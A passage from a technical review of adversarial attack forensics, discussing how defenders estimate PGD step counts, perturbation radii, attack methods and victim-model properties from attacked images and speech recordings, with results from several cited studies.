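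This comparison depends only partly on the assumption of equal numbers. If a fraction f of the PGD images have 12 steps, the constant guess has an error of 4√(1 − f). This is at most 4, so the direct method is less accurate than the constant guess for any f. The co-occurrence method would be more accurate than the constant guess if fewer than about 27% of the images had 12 steps, and the Laplacian method would be if fewer than about 16% did.

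The networks estimated step size more accurately. Always predicting 2 gives an error of √(2/3), or 0.82, and all three networks had clearly lower errors. But they could achieve this just by distinguishing 1 from 3. A network that always predicted those two values correctly, and predicted either 1 or 3 whenever the true value was 2, would have an error of 0.58, almost the same as the direct method's 0.567. If the direct method estimated the other step sizes correctly, its typical error on PGD images with α = 2 was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1 that the formula allows for these images. For the co-occurrence method, the figure is 0.93.

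There is good evidence that a network can distinguish PGD steps of 1 level from steps of 3, but almost no evidence that it can estimate a step size it was not trained on. Results for FGSM were slightly better. By the same calculation, the typical error at α = 2 was between 0.8 and 0.9, so the networks' estimates did move a little towards the correct value.

That is disappointing, because unclipped PGD that starts from the clean image leaves gaps between pixel values that are 4 levels wide for α = 2, compared with 2 and 6 for the training step sizes of 1 and 3. A program that measured those gaps in a smooth part of the image could identify α = 2 without training on it. A network that only has to distinguish α = 1 from α = 3 doesn't need to learn to measure gaps, because many cruder differences also separate the two.

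### Why good recognition gave bad estimates

Part of the problem is the weighted average. It treats the network's outputs as measures of closeness, so for an image made with 12 steps, the network should give equal weight to 8 and 16. But it was trained with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when all the weight is on the correct class, and no training image had an even split as its target. A network trained this way will often be confident about unfamiliar images too. If it gives 0.97 to α = 1 and K = 16 and 0.01 to each of the other three PGD classes in the group, the estimate is 15.8 steps, regardless of the true number.

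Goebel and colleagues suggest overfitting as another reason. The image contains the most information, which helped the direct network on the classes it had trained on. The other two inputs discard some of that information, so networks trained on them may overfit less.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though. A network that predicted 8 and 16 steps correctly at every step size, and predicted either 8 or 16 for each 12-step image, would have an error of only 2.31. The actual errors were much larger, so the networks must also have predicted the wrong count for many images with 8 or 16 steps. They hardly ever did so at step sizes of 1 and 3, so most of these mistakes must be in the images with a step size of 2.

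The direct network's error of 4.17 shows how large those mistakes were. It corresponds to a mean squared error of 17.4, or a total of 156.5 over nine equally common settings. The three 12-step settings can contribute at most 16 each, and the four settings from the training data contribute about 1 in total. That leaves at least 107 for the two remaining settings, α = 2 with K = 8 and α = 2 with K = 16, so the typical error on those images was at least 7.3 steps out of a possible 8. The network therefore answered near 16 for most of the 8-step images and near 8 for most of the 16-step images, whereas random guessing between the two would have been wrong only half the time.

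A network that classified images by perturbation size would make these same mistakes. If each step moves a pixel up or down at random, the typical change after K steps of size α is α√K levels. The table shows the result of matching each of the nine settings to the training setting with the nearest typical change.

| True α | True K | Typical change (levels) | Nearest training setting | Error in K |
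|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | α = 1, K = 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3.5 | α = 1, K = 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 4.0 | α = 1, K = 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | α = 1, K = 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 6.9 | α = 3, K = 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.0 | α = 3, K = 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | α = 3, K = 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.4 | α = 3, K = 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 12.0 | α = 3, K = 16 | 0 |

This imaginary network has a root-mean-square error of 4.42 for step count and 0.58 for step size, compared with 4.17 and 0.567 for the direct method. It would also easily recognise the four training settings, because their typical changes of 2.8, 4.0, 8.5 and 12.0 levels are far apart. It could separate 8 steps from 16 nearly perfectly without measuring step count itself.

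The direct network's confusions between FGSM and PGD support the same conclusion. FGSM with α = 3 changes nearly every pixel by 3 levels, close to the typical change of 2.8 levels for PGD with α = 1 and K = 8. When the attacks targeted VGG16, the network mistook 8.7% of those FGSM images for that PGD attack. When they targeted ResNet50, it mistook 4.2% of those PGD images for that FGSM attack. These were its largest confusions between the two methods.

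The Laplacian network doesn't fit this explanation as well. When the true setting was α = 3 and K = 16, it predicted α = 1 and K = 16 for about 29% of images, and α = 3 and K = 8 for less than 1%, even though the second prediction is much closer in size. The network seems to have learned something that 16-step attacks have in common at different step sizes, which would be a real trace of the step count. But this did not help much with new settings. A network that identified the training settings perfectly and chose between 8 and 16 at random for everything else would have an error of 3.53, close to the Laplacian method's 3.66 and the co-occurrence method's 3.42.

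### The missing radius

Whether perturbation size can indicate step count depends on the radius ε, which Goebel and colleagues do not list for their PGD attacks. PGD can change a pixel by at most αK, which is 8, 16, 24 and 48 levels for the four training settings. If ε was 48 or more, clipping never happened, and more steps meant larger perturbations. If ε was 8, clipping could affect every setting except α = 1 with K = 8, and the later steps would have added much less to the size. Telling 8 steps from 16 would then have required other evidence, which some images do not contain.

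Their description of PGD is inconsistent about what gets clipped. According to the text, the attack clips its intermediate results to stay within ε of the clean image, but the printed formula clips each step separately. An attack programmed from the formula could move a pixel by as much as αK, provided α is no larger than ε. The near-perfect separation of 8 from 16 steps is therefore weak evidence about how well the two can be separated for an ordinary attack at ε = 8/255.

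An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying only K, with α fixed and ε fixed at a radius small enough that every attack reaches it. Another could train on settings that produce perturbations of equal size, such as α = 2 with K = 8 and α = 1 with K = 32, so that size no longer helps distinguish them. Sorting the existing test images by setting would also help, because the size explanation predicts large errors in the step count at α = 2 and small ones for 8 and 16 steps at α = 1 and α = 3.

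If clipping is rare, a defender could still estimate K despite the confounding with size, by first finding α from the gaps and then working out K from the size. The defender would have to calibrate the estimate of K on known attacks, because real gradients do not change sign at random. None of the three networks seems to have learned to combine the gaps and the size in this way.

### Who else has measured the step count?

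Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) cite five earlier works on identifying attack methods and their settings, none of which estimates the step count. Their paper, *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, gives the perturbation radius and the step count as examples of the settings these works aim to identify, which can give the impression that they estimate both.

| Work | What it infers | Treatment of the step count |
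|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Patel | Whether an attack resembles PGD, and which of four radii it used | 100, varied in one side experiment |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | Attack, norm and radius | 250 for PGD |
| Wang and colleagues | Attack family and method | Not among the settings they varied |
| Guo and colleagues | Attack, victim model, and ε or κ | 100 for PGD, 500 for C&W |
| Maini and colleagues | Type of perturbation | Not part of the task |

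The last of these, *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022), sorts attacked images by type, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, to send each one to a classifier trained against that type. The sorting does not involve the step count. Yao and colleagues do cite the experiment by Goebel and colleagues, but they list it among works on estimating the perturbation itself.

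Step size has also received little attention. Guo and colleagues held it fixed, Nicholson and Emanuele made it depend on the radius, and Wang and colleagues did not try to estimate it.

The side experiment is in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou and Patel, 2022). Their detector uses the victim model to continue the attack from the image it receives, and measures how consistently the model's gradients point in the same direction. The gradients are more consistent if the image has already been attacked. Zhou and Patel attacked CIFAR-10 images with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, using different numbers of steps. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, the detector caught 79.2% of attacks with 100 steps, 64.1% with 25, 33.1% with 10 and 7.1% with 5.

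The signal clearly depends on the step count, but it also depends on the radius. Zhou and Patel's detection rate was 32.3% for attacks with 100 steps and a radius of 8/255, about the same as for 10 steps and a radius of 16/255. The comparison is rough because they trained a separate detector for each radius. They attribute the lower detection rate at few steps to the small perturbations such attacks produce. A defender who saw a weak signal could not tell whether the attacker had used few steps or a small radius, the same difficulty as in the results of Goebel and colleagues.

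Yao and colleagues varied the step count to test a network that infers properties of the victim model, such as its activation function, from the perturbation. PGD took 10 steps in their main experiments, but in an appendix they tried 20, 40 and 80, with ε = 8/255 and the true perturbation δ as the network's input. Accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 95.1% for every combination of training and test step counts. Step size mattered more. Training and testing at α = 1/255 gave 95.1%, while mixing α = 1/255 with α = 2.5/255 gave 89% to 90%.

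This is indirect evidence that the step count leaves a weaker trace in the perturbation than the step size does once the radius limits the attack. With α = 1/255, ten steps are enough to reach a radius of 8/255, so later steps can rearrange the perturbation but can't move any pixel further than that from its original value. The evidence doesn't prove that the step count can't be recovered, because the network wasn't trained to estimate it. Training a network to distinguish 10 steps from 80 on the same perturbations would have tested that directly.

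No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the step count from images, although a little-known one may exist. In more recent work, Choi and colleagues judge an inferred attacker partly by whether its perturbations on new inputs resemble the real attacker's, but it could pass that test with the wrong number of steps.

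## Does access to the attacked model help?

A defender who owns the attacked model can run it on the suspect image and compute gradients, which none of the pixel-based methods do. Zhou and Patel, whose detector responded to the step count, use this access to estimate the radius and infer how the attacker worked. They trained on only 50 photographs per dataset. But on two of the three networks they tested, their radius estimate had a larger average error than guessing 4/255 for every image.

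### Continuing the attack from the suspect image

The detector runs a new attack, or probe, starting from the suspect image x′. The probe uses the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, and takes six steps of size 2/255 while staying within 8/255 of x′.

An attack needs a label to push the image away from, and the defender doesn't know the true one. Zhou and Patel observed that PGD tends to move the true class to the bottom of the model's ranking, so the probe pushes the image away from whichever class the model now ranks last. The probe continues from where the earlier attack stopped if x′ is already adversarial, and starts a new attack if x′ is clean.

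The probe produces seven points, x′ itself and the image after each step. At each point the defender computes the gradient of every class's score fₙ with respect to the pixels. For each class, a 7 by 7 matrix compares the gradients at every pair of points:

s(i, j) = cos(∇fₙ(x′ + dᵢ), ∇fₙ(x′ + dⱼ)),

where dᵢ is the change the probe has made after i steps. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The defender keeps the matrix with the highest average and fits it with the curve

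A · exp(−|i − j| / σ).

A sets the height of the curve, and σ sets how slowly the similarity falls with distance. With A = 1, a σ of 1 gives a similarity of 0.37 for neighbouring points and 0.14 for points two steps apart, while a σ of 4 gives 0.78 and 0.61. Attacked images tend to have a larger σ and a smaller A than clean ones.

These two numbers are the input to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points. With so few numbers per image, 50 clean and 50 attacked images are enough to place the boundary. Zhou and Patel report little gain beyond about 200 images in total.

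The method takes little compute to train but is slow to run on large networks. For ResNet-152, with its 1,000 ImageNet classes, computing all the gradients at one point took 161 seconds on a Titan Xp graphics card. Seven points therefore take about 19 minutes per image, and Zhou and Patel tested only 512 ImageNet photographs.

### Why an attacked image gives more consistent gradients

The explanation builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that attacks exploit a network's linear behaviour. In the weighted-sum cat classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every point, so every cosine in the matrix would be 1. In a real network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes. Zhou and Patel conjecture that PGD moves an image to places where the gradient changes direction less.

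The probe ran for 48 steps from clean photographs, and on all three networks the gradients at nearby points became more similar as it went on. An image that PGD has already attacked resembles a point partway along that path, so a probe starting from such an image finds similar gradients at nearby points from its first steps.

A larger radius ε lets the attacker travel further along the path, so the effect grows with ε. More steps also take the attacker further, which is why the detector responded to the step count as well as the radius. A defender would therefore underestimate the radius of an attacker who took few steps.

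Other measurements cast doubt on linearity as the general explanation. ReLU networks are linear only within small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction. But that result is for a single straight step from a clean image, whereas the probe follows a path with many turns.

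Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed 20-step PGD attacks on a small network trained on pictures of clothing. For the normally trained version, the similarity between successive gradients fell along the path, the opposite of what Zhou and Patel saw. One possible reason is that Durgule compared gradients of the loss, which are weighted sums of the gradients of the class scores. The weights depend on the model's current probabilities, which change during an attack, so the loss gradient can turn even if the gradient of every class score stays fixed. Another is that his network was much smaller. The difference is still a good reason for a defender to check that the effect exists on their own model before relying on it.

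Adversarial training removes most of the effect. Zhou and Patel computed the matrices for versions of ResNet-50 trained against attacks of 4/255 and 8/255. The gradients were already very consistent on clean photographs, and the fitted numbers for clean and attacked images almost completely overlapped. This agrees with *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), which measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction:

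|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|.

The loss became more linear as training used more PGD steps. A defender who has trained the model this way will therefore learn little from the probe.

### From four yes-or-no answers to a radius

Zhou and Patel trained four support vector machines for each network, each to separate clean images from images attacked at a single radius: 2, 4, 8 or 16 (out of 255). To estimate an unknown radius, the defender runs all four and counts how many classify the image as attacked. A count of zero means the image is clean, and counts of one, two, three and four mean radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16, respectively. For an image attacked at 8/255, the first three classifiers should detect the attack and the last should not.

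No classifier learned to tell one radius from another. The count works only if the fitted numbers move steadily further from those of clean images as ε grows, so that an image attacked at 16/255 also lies beyond the boundary for 2/255.

The published error is the average distance between the true and estimated counts, on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaged over five PGD-like attacks, it was 1.53 for ResNet-18, 1.50 for ResNet-152 and 1.16 for a Swin transformer, a network that uses attention in place of most convolutions. The table gives the results for BIM, the attack used in training. Detection and false alarm rates are percentages, and the last three columns are for a defender who does not know the radius.

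| Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Any ε | False alarms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 79.2 | 30.9 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| Swin, ImageNet | 4.1 | 13.7 | 77.3 | 97.9 | 49.1 | 2.0 | 0.96 |

The results for C&W show that the published errors include clean images. The probe hardly ever detects that attack, and its error there was between 1.99 and 2.03. Answering "clean" every time gives an average error of 2.0 over all five counts, but 2.5 over the four attacked ones. With clean images included, always answering 4/255 gives errors of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1.2. Both ResNets did worse than that, and the Swin transformer did slightly better on average.

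Two failed classifiers explain the ResNet-18 result. The classifiers for 2/255 and 4/255 caught 0.0% of the attacks they were trained to catch and raised 0.0% false alarms, so they apparently gave a negative result for every image they were tested on. If they did the same for stronger attacks, the count of positive results could never exceed two, and the system would report at most 4/255 for an image attacked at 16/255.

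The error fits this explanation. Answering "clean" for one clean image and one image attacked at each of the four radii gives a total error of 10, while an average error of 1.55 gives 7.75. The yes answers therefore reduced the total by 2.25. The system flagged 30.9% of the four attacked images, or 1.24 on average, so its counts for flagged images averaged about 1.8, assuming overestimates were rare. Yet nearly all the flagged images must have had true counts of three or four.

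Zhou and Patel adjusted the training weight of clean images to limit false alarms. They say the estimate need not be precise because a single yes is enough to detect an attack. The method might estimate ε better with boundaries chosen for that purpose.

They compared the probe with a pixel-based detector, which tests more directly whether access to the model helps. The detector uses 18 statistics describing how natural photographs look, and they retrained it on 50 clean and 50 attacked images per radius. Against BIM on ResNet-152, the detector caught 19.1% of attacks at 4/255 and 39.6% at 8/255, compared with 4.7% and 20.5% for the probe. At 16/255, it caught 47.2%, compared with 91.6% for the probe. With the radius unknown, the detector did better on ResNet-152 (41.6% against 30.6%) and the probe did better on the Swin transformer (49.1% against 44.2%). On CIFAR-10, the detector caught almost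 no attacks.

The probe thus helps most at large radii, where the marks an attack leaves in the pixels are also strongest. Nicholson and Emanuele's network identified radii of 8/255 and below from pixels with far fewer mistakes, but it was trained on more than 100,000 images.

### What an alarm implies about the attacker

The probe finds consistent gradients only if it continues roughly the same attack. Zhou and Patel list five conditions for this, and argue that a defender who sees the effect can infer that all five hold:

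- The attacker took many steps, which rules out FGSM.
- The attacker used the gradients of this model, so they probably had a copy of it.
- The attacker limited the perturbation in the same norm as the probe, normally ℓ∞.
- The attacker maximised the same loss as the probe, normally cross-entropy.
- The label the attacker pushed away from is related to the one the probe uses, so the least-likely class is a clue to the true class.

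They tested the first four by changing the attack and keeping the probe the same. The table shows how often, in percent, the system raised an alarm when the radius was unknown.

| Attack | Condition broken | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | None | 30.9 | 30.6 | 49.1 |
| FGSM | Many steps | 3.4 | 18.6 | 27.1 |
| NES, which estimates gradients from the model's scores | Model's own gradients | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
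| BIM limited in ℓ2 | Same norm | 49.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| BIM with the DLR loss, based on differences between scores | Same loss | 2.1 | 18.9 | 27.5 |

The best-supported inference is that the attacker used the model's own gradients. Two attacks that took their gradients from a substitute, ResNet-50, also raised alarms for only 1.6% to 8.2% of images. An alarm is therefore evidence that someone has obtained the model itself, which a defender would want to know whatever the other settings. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Swin transformer's system also raised an alarm for 10.2% of images with random noise added.

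The other inferences depend on the network. On the Swin transformer, an alarm multiplies the odds of BIM over FGSM by only 1.8 (49.1 divided by 27.1), and the odds of cross-entropy over the DLR loss by about the same. On ResNet-18 those factors are 9 and 15, but an alarm is evidence against the ℓ∞ norm because the ℓ2 attacks triggered it more often. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence on every network, since the system missed at least half of the BIM attacks that met every condition.

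A defender can learn more by changing the probe. When Zhou and Patel switched the probe to the DLR loss, attacks that used that loss produced the effect again. A defender could run several probes with different losses and norms and see which one gives the most consistent gradients. The evidence for this is a set of CIFAR-10 plots, without a measured accuracy. Targeted attacks, which push the image towards a chosen wrong class, need a different probe that continues towards the class the model now prefers.

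A test of the condition on labels varied the label the probe pushes away from. The effect was strongest with the least-likely class, moderate with a random one and weakest with the model's current answer. This suggests repairing the model's answer by replacing it with the least-likely class whenever the system raises an alarm. For BIM at 16/255, the repair raised the Swin transformer's accuracy from 0% to 97.9%, and ResNet-18's from 0% to 62.4%. On ResNet-152, accuracy reached only 0.4%, although the system caught 91.6% of the attacks. There the least-likely class was related to the true class but seldom the same.

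### How hard the trace is to hide

An attacker who knows about the probe could try to fool the model while keeping the gradients inconsistent. Zhou and Patel argue that this would take too much memory and time. The attacker would need the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that shows how the gradients change with each pixel value. It has one entry for every pair of pixel values, so for a 224 by 224 colour image it would take 84.4 gibibytes of memory. Even for a small CIFAR-10 image, they calculate that 100 attack steps, with seven Hessians per step, would take 4.1 hours.

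That calculation assumes that the attacker builds the full Hessian, which isn't necessary. The attacker wants to reduce a single number, the overall size of the similarity matrix. Standard software can find its gradient by differentiating through the gradient calculation. This takes about as much computation as several ordinary gradients and doesn't require storing a Hessian.

The two ResNets have a different protection. They use ReLU units, so the second derivatives of their class scores are zero within each linear region. An attacker who relies on those derivatives would get no direction to move in, so they would need a smoothed copy of the network to compute the attack. The Swin transformer lacks this protection because it uses smooth functions.

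Zhou and Patel also tried an existing evasion method that searches between the clean and attacked images for a less conspicuous point. On the Swin transformer, the method lowered the detection rate only from 49.1% to 42.8%. It also weakened the attack, raising the model's accuracy from 1.5% to 24.0%.

But an attacker can switch to an attack that doesn't leave this trace, which Zhou and Patel acknowledge is much simpler than disguising PGD. For example, the system flagged only 1.2% to 2.3% of C&W images, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

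### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

C&W minimises the perturbation, so it tends to stop just past the boundary between two classes. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) run C&W on the suspect image and measure how far the image has to move before the model's predicted class changes. A clean image usually has to move much further than one already attacked with C&W.

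For the ℓ2 version with a confidence κ of zero, the distances for clean and attacked images provably separate perfectly as the number of steps in the original attack grows, under some assumptions about the network and the second attack's settings. In experiments with 1,000 steps, an attacked image had a shorter distance than a clean one in 99.1% of random pairs on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet.

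The distance therefore contains some information about the step count, because a longer first attack ends closer to the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues did not try to estimate the count from it, which would be hard for long attacks because they all end very near the boundary. The distance contains little information about the first attack's norm. An ℓ2 second attack separated clean CIFAR-10 images from ℓ∞ attacks as well as it did from ℓ2 ones, with 99.2% of pairs in the right order.

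Guo and colleagues had trouble inferring the confidence κ from the image alone, but it should be much easier to infer with access to the model. Once the wrong class leads by κ, the attack can improve its objective only by shrinking the perturbation. The finished image should therefore have a lead of about κ, which a defender can measure by running the model and subtracting the two scores. This reasoning is derived from the attack's formula, and it fails if the attacker used a substitute model.

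Access to the model helps recover DeepFool's overshoot but is not enough on its own. The distance from the image back to the decision boundary equals the overshoot multiplied by the length of the perturbation that first reached the boundary. The defender can use the model to measure this distance, but still needs an estimate of δ to get the length.

Attacking an adversarial image a second time can also recover its true label. In the ℓ2 experiments of Rottmann and colleagues, this returned 99.9% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of attacked ImageNet images to their original class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) extends the approach to images and speech, with up to seven attack methods. It pushes a known adversarial example away from its current class until the model's prediction changes, then takes the new prediction as the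 true label. This needs no training and no estimate of the attack's settings, but it needs a separate detector because it would turn a correct prediction on a clean image into a wrong one.

Morimoto and colleagues expect their method to have difficulty with images far from the boundary, which some attacks without gradient access produce, and with targeted attacks towards a class to which the model originally assigned a low probability. Zhou and Patel's repair works best on images that PGD has pushed far past the boundary, so a defender would need some idea of the attack before choosing between the two methods.

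## Do the estimates hold for attacks and images the defender has not seen?

Researchers mostly tested the networks described so far on new photographs, but with the same attacks, radii and victim models as in training. A real attacker may use different ones, and a website may shrink or compress the picture before the defender sees it. In the widest tests of such changes, researchers inferred something other than the attacker's settings. Yao and colleagues inferred properties of the victim model, and researchers working on speech inferred the attack method and the relative size of the perturbation.

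### Inferring the victim model

Yao and colleagues trained 135 victim models to classify CIFAR-10 images. They combined five architectures with three kernel sizes (the width in pixels of the window each filter covers), three activation functions (the non-linear function between layers) and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They attacked these models with FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, Square Attack, and two methods that estimate gradients from the model's outputs, NES and ZO-signSGD. They then used a small network with four convolutional layers to infer the victim's properties.

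When the defender has only the attacked image, a second network g estimates the perturbation and passes it to the classifier h. Yao and colleagues train both to minimise

β · MAE(g(x′), δ) + Σᵢ CE(h(g(x′)), yᵢ),

averaged over the training images. MAE is the mean absolute error, CE is the cross-entropy, yᵢ is the correct value of property i, and β is a weight set to 1. As in the system of Souri and colleagues, the classification term can pull the estimate away from δ, though training in stages may limit this effect. The classifier first learned from true perturbations and the estimator from denoising alone, and only then did the two train together.

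The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for kernel size, activation function and sparsity. It covers the 27 victims that use the ResNet9 architecture. Each property has three possible values, so random guessing would score 33%. The radius was 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for ℓ2 PGD.

| Attack | Attacked image x′ | Estimated δ | True δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80 | 94.15 | 96.89 |
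| PGD, ℓ∞ | 66.62 | 83.20 | 95.07 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 53.42 | 82.58 | 99.64 |
| C&W, ℓ2 | 35.42 | 64.46 | 96.66 |
| NES | 40.80 | 58.85 | 83.33 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 38.92 | 44.14 | 44.37 |

For ℓ∞ PGD, the estimator closes a little over half of the gap between working from the image and working from the true perturbation δ. When the defender has the true δ, the two ℓ2 attacks reveal as much about the victim as the gradient-based ℓ∞ attacks do, but estimating δ loses more of that information for the ℓ2 attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele had the same difficulty with ℓ2 attacks when they inferred the radius from JPEG fingerprints.

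The share of images for which the network got every property right is much lower than these averages. With all 135 victims, and with architecture as one of the four properties, the network identified all four for 73% of ℓ∞ PGD images from the true δ and 46% from the estimated δ. For C&W, the figures were 79% and 19%. Random guessing would get all four right less than 1% of the time.

The estimator can also fail when the perturbation is small. For ℓ2 PGD with a radius of 0.25 against ResNet18, accuracy with the estimated δ was 70.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 35.7% on Tiny ImageNet, where the true δ gave 99.7%. A Tiny ImageNet image has four times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a perturbation of the same length changes each value half as much, by about 0.6 of a grey level instead of 1.2. A defender can't assume an estimator that works at one image size will work at another.

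Inferring the victim model is useful in practice when an attacker has built the attack on a substitute model. Yao and colleagues found that a defender can resist such an attack by running a model whose properties differ from the substitute's. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 0% to 10.9% when only the sparsity differed, to 50.1% when only the activation function differed, and to 66.3% when all three properties differed. Sparsity was also the hardest property for their network to infer. Both results probably occur because models that differ only in sparsity have similar gradients, so an attack on one also works on the other and looks much the same.

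### Which attacks resemble one another

Yao and colleagues also trained the network on one attack and tested it on another. Accuracy held up best within three groups:

- ℓ∞ attacks that use gradients: FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD and the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack.
- ℓ2 attacks: C&W, ℓ2 PGD and the ℓ2 version of AutoAttack.
- Attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs: NES and ZO-signSGD.

The split between the norms is understandable because one-step ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks change pixels by different amounts, even though they push an image in similar directions. FGSM, the ℓ∞ attack, changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, while an ℓ2 attack changes a few pixels a lot and most very little. Training a network on one kind of perturbation therefore doesn't expose it to the pixel values of the other.

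Square Attack belongs to none of these groups. Training on it did not help with other attacks, or vice versa. Its squares are random, so the victim model has little influence on the pattern.

Yao and colleagues then trained on four attacks together: ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ2 PGD, C&W and ZO-signSGD. Accuracy improved on every attack except Square Attack. The training set did not include FGSM, AutoAttack or NES, but it did include an attack similar to each, so a defender may not need examples of every attack as long as the training data include something similar.

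Accuracy also fell when the training and test radii differed, and it fell further as the gap grew. The victim's properties don't depend on the radius, so the network had evidently learned patterns specific to perturbations of a certain size. A defender who wants to identify the victim would have to estimate the radius first or train on many radii. Other kinds of attribution could have the same problem.

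The step count mattered much less, as the earlier comparison showed, and so did most changes of step size. Accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 96.2% for every combination of step sizes of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 levels, and fell clearly only when one of these was mixed with a step size of 1. Clipping may explain the drop. These attacks took ten steps with a radius of 8. Starting from the clean value, a pixel needs at least eight steps in the same direction to reach the limit at α = 1 but only four at α = 2.5, so far fewer pixels would reach it at the smallest step size.

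Accuracy also fell rapidly when the attacks targeted an architecture absent from the network's training data. Attacks on adversarially trained models were hard to attribute even after training on them, and a network trained on attacks against ordinary models did poorly on them. Yao and colleagues explain this by the smaller gradients of such models. That can't be the whole explanation for FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD, because they use only the gradient's sign, and halving the gradient everywhere would leave their perturbations unchanged. For these attacks, the pattern of signs must also be less distinctive.

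### What the victim results imply for the settings

Conclusions about the victim don't carry over directly to the settings, because a perturbation can reveal its radius clearly while revealing almost nothing about the victim. Two results on Square Attack show this. Given the true δ, Yao and colleagues' network could infer almost nothing about the model that Square Attack had targeted. Nicholson and Emanuele's network correctly identified both the attack and its radius for 99.4% of true perturbations. Square Attack at four radii made up nearly a quarter of its classes, so the network must have recognised almost all of the Square Attack perturbations.

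In principle, an estimate of the radius should transfer between ℓ∞ attacks better than an estimate of the victim's properties, because the largest pixel change is normally ε whichever of these attacks is used. But this only helps if the network has learned to measure the largest change. A network that relies on the overall strength of the noise instead will give wrong estimates on a new attack.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) gives an example of how large the error could be. Its detector needs no training and computes a single number from how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. On a standard test photograph of peppers, FGSM at ε = 16/255 multiplied that number by 4.1 to 5.0, depending on the version of the detector, while PGD at the same radius multiplied it by only 1.9 to 2.2. A defender who had learned from FGSM how the number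 depends on ε would therefore underestimate the radius of this PGD attack. Corbino used only one photograph, but the difference is in the expected direction, since FGSM moves almost every pixel to the limit and PGD leaves many short of it.

Nicholson and Emanuele included all their attacks in training, as did Guo and colleagues, so neither study measured a trained network's error on unseen attacks. The closest test used speech recordings.

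### Evidence from speech

An attacker can alter a recording in the same way as a picture, by adding a small perturbation to the values of the sound wave. In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) attacked a speaker-identification network using recordings of celebrities. They used FGSM, its iterative version, and both PGD and C&W under three norms each. They trained a network to classify each recording as clean or by the type of attack.

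They also chose the attacks' settings at random, which most of the image studies did not do. The largest allowed radius was 10,000 times the smallest. PGD took between 10 and 100 steps, and its step size varied independently of the radius. The network was still right for 90.2% of recordings. Clean recordings were among the easiest to classify, and the figure would be 84.5% if all nine classes counted equally. The defender can therefore still name the method when an attacker varies the settings, provided that the training data cover the variation.

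The network did worst on ℓ2 PGD, which it classified correctly 42.7% of the time and misclassified as ℓ1 PGD 46.5% of the time. Thaker and colleagues found a similar confusion between norms with images.

A separate network estimated the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which compares the strength of the recording with that of the perturbation. At 20 decibels the perturbation's amplitude is a tenth of the recording's, and at 60 it is a thousandth. The network chose among seven levels, from 0 to 60 decibels in steps of 10. At levels from 0 to 50 decibels it was right for 67% to 91% of attacks, but at 60 it was right for only 27%. When it was wrong at 50 decibels or below, it was nearly always off by one level.

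This ratio is the closest thing in the speech experiments to an estimate of the radius. However, the same radius gives a higher ratio for a loud recording than for a quiet one, so a defender would have to correct for loudness. The levels are also coarse, at ten decibels apart, which is a factor of 3.2 in amplitude. For an image attacked at 8/255, an error of one level would correspond to an estimate of about 2.5/255 or 25/255.

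Villalba and colleagues then tried the two networks on attacks against speech recognition, where the victim transcribes words instead of identifying a voice. The attacks were versions of FGSM and PGD, as in training, but they came from different software. The network that named attacks was right only 5% of the time and labeled about half of the attacked recordings as clean. The other network did much better without retraining, and its estimate was within 10 decibels of the true ratio for more than 88% of attacks at 0 to 40 decibels.

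Fitting a simple classifier to the first network's output, using only 100 recordings from the new task, improved naming of the attacks. Accuracy rose to 50% with clean recordings included (chance is 20%) and 60% without them (chance is 25%). The network's output therefore contained useful information about these attacks, but interpreting it required new examples.

### An attack missing from the training data

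In a harder test, Villalba and colleagues removed every version of C&W from training and then tested whether the system could tell if two recordings had been attacked in the same way. This comparison can be made even for attacks that were not in the training data. The table gives the equal error rate in percent, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts differing pairs as often as it wrongly rejects matching pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

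| Question about two recordings | Attacks in training | Unseen C&W attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same method and norm? | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Same norm? | 7.8 | 36.6 |
| Same signal-to-perturbation ratio? | 7.9 | 44.2 |

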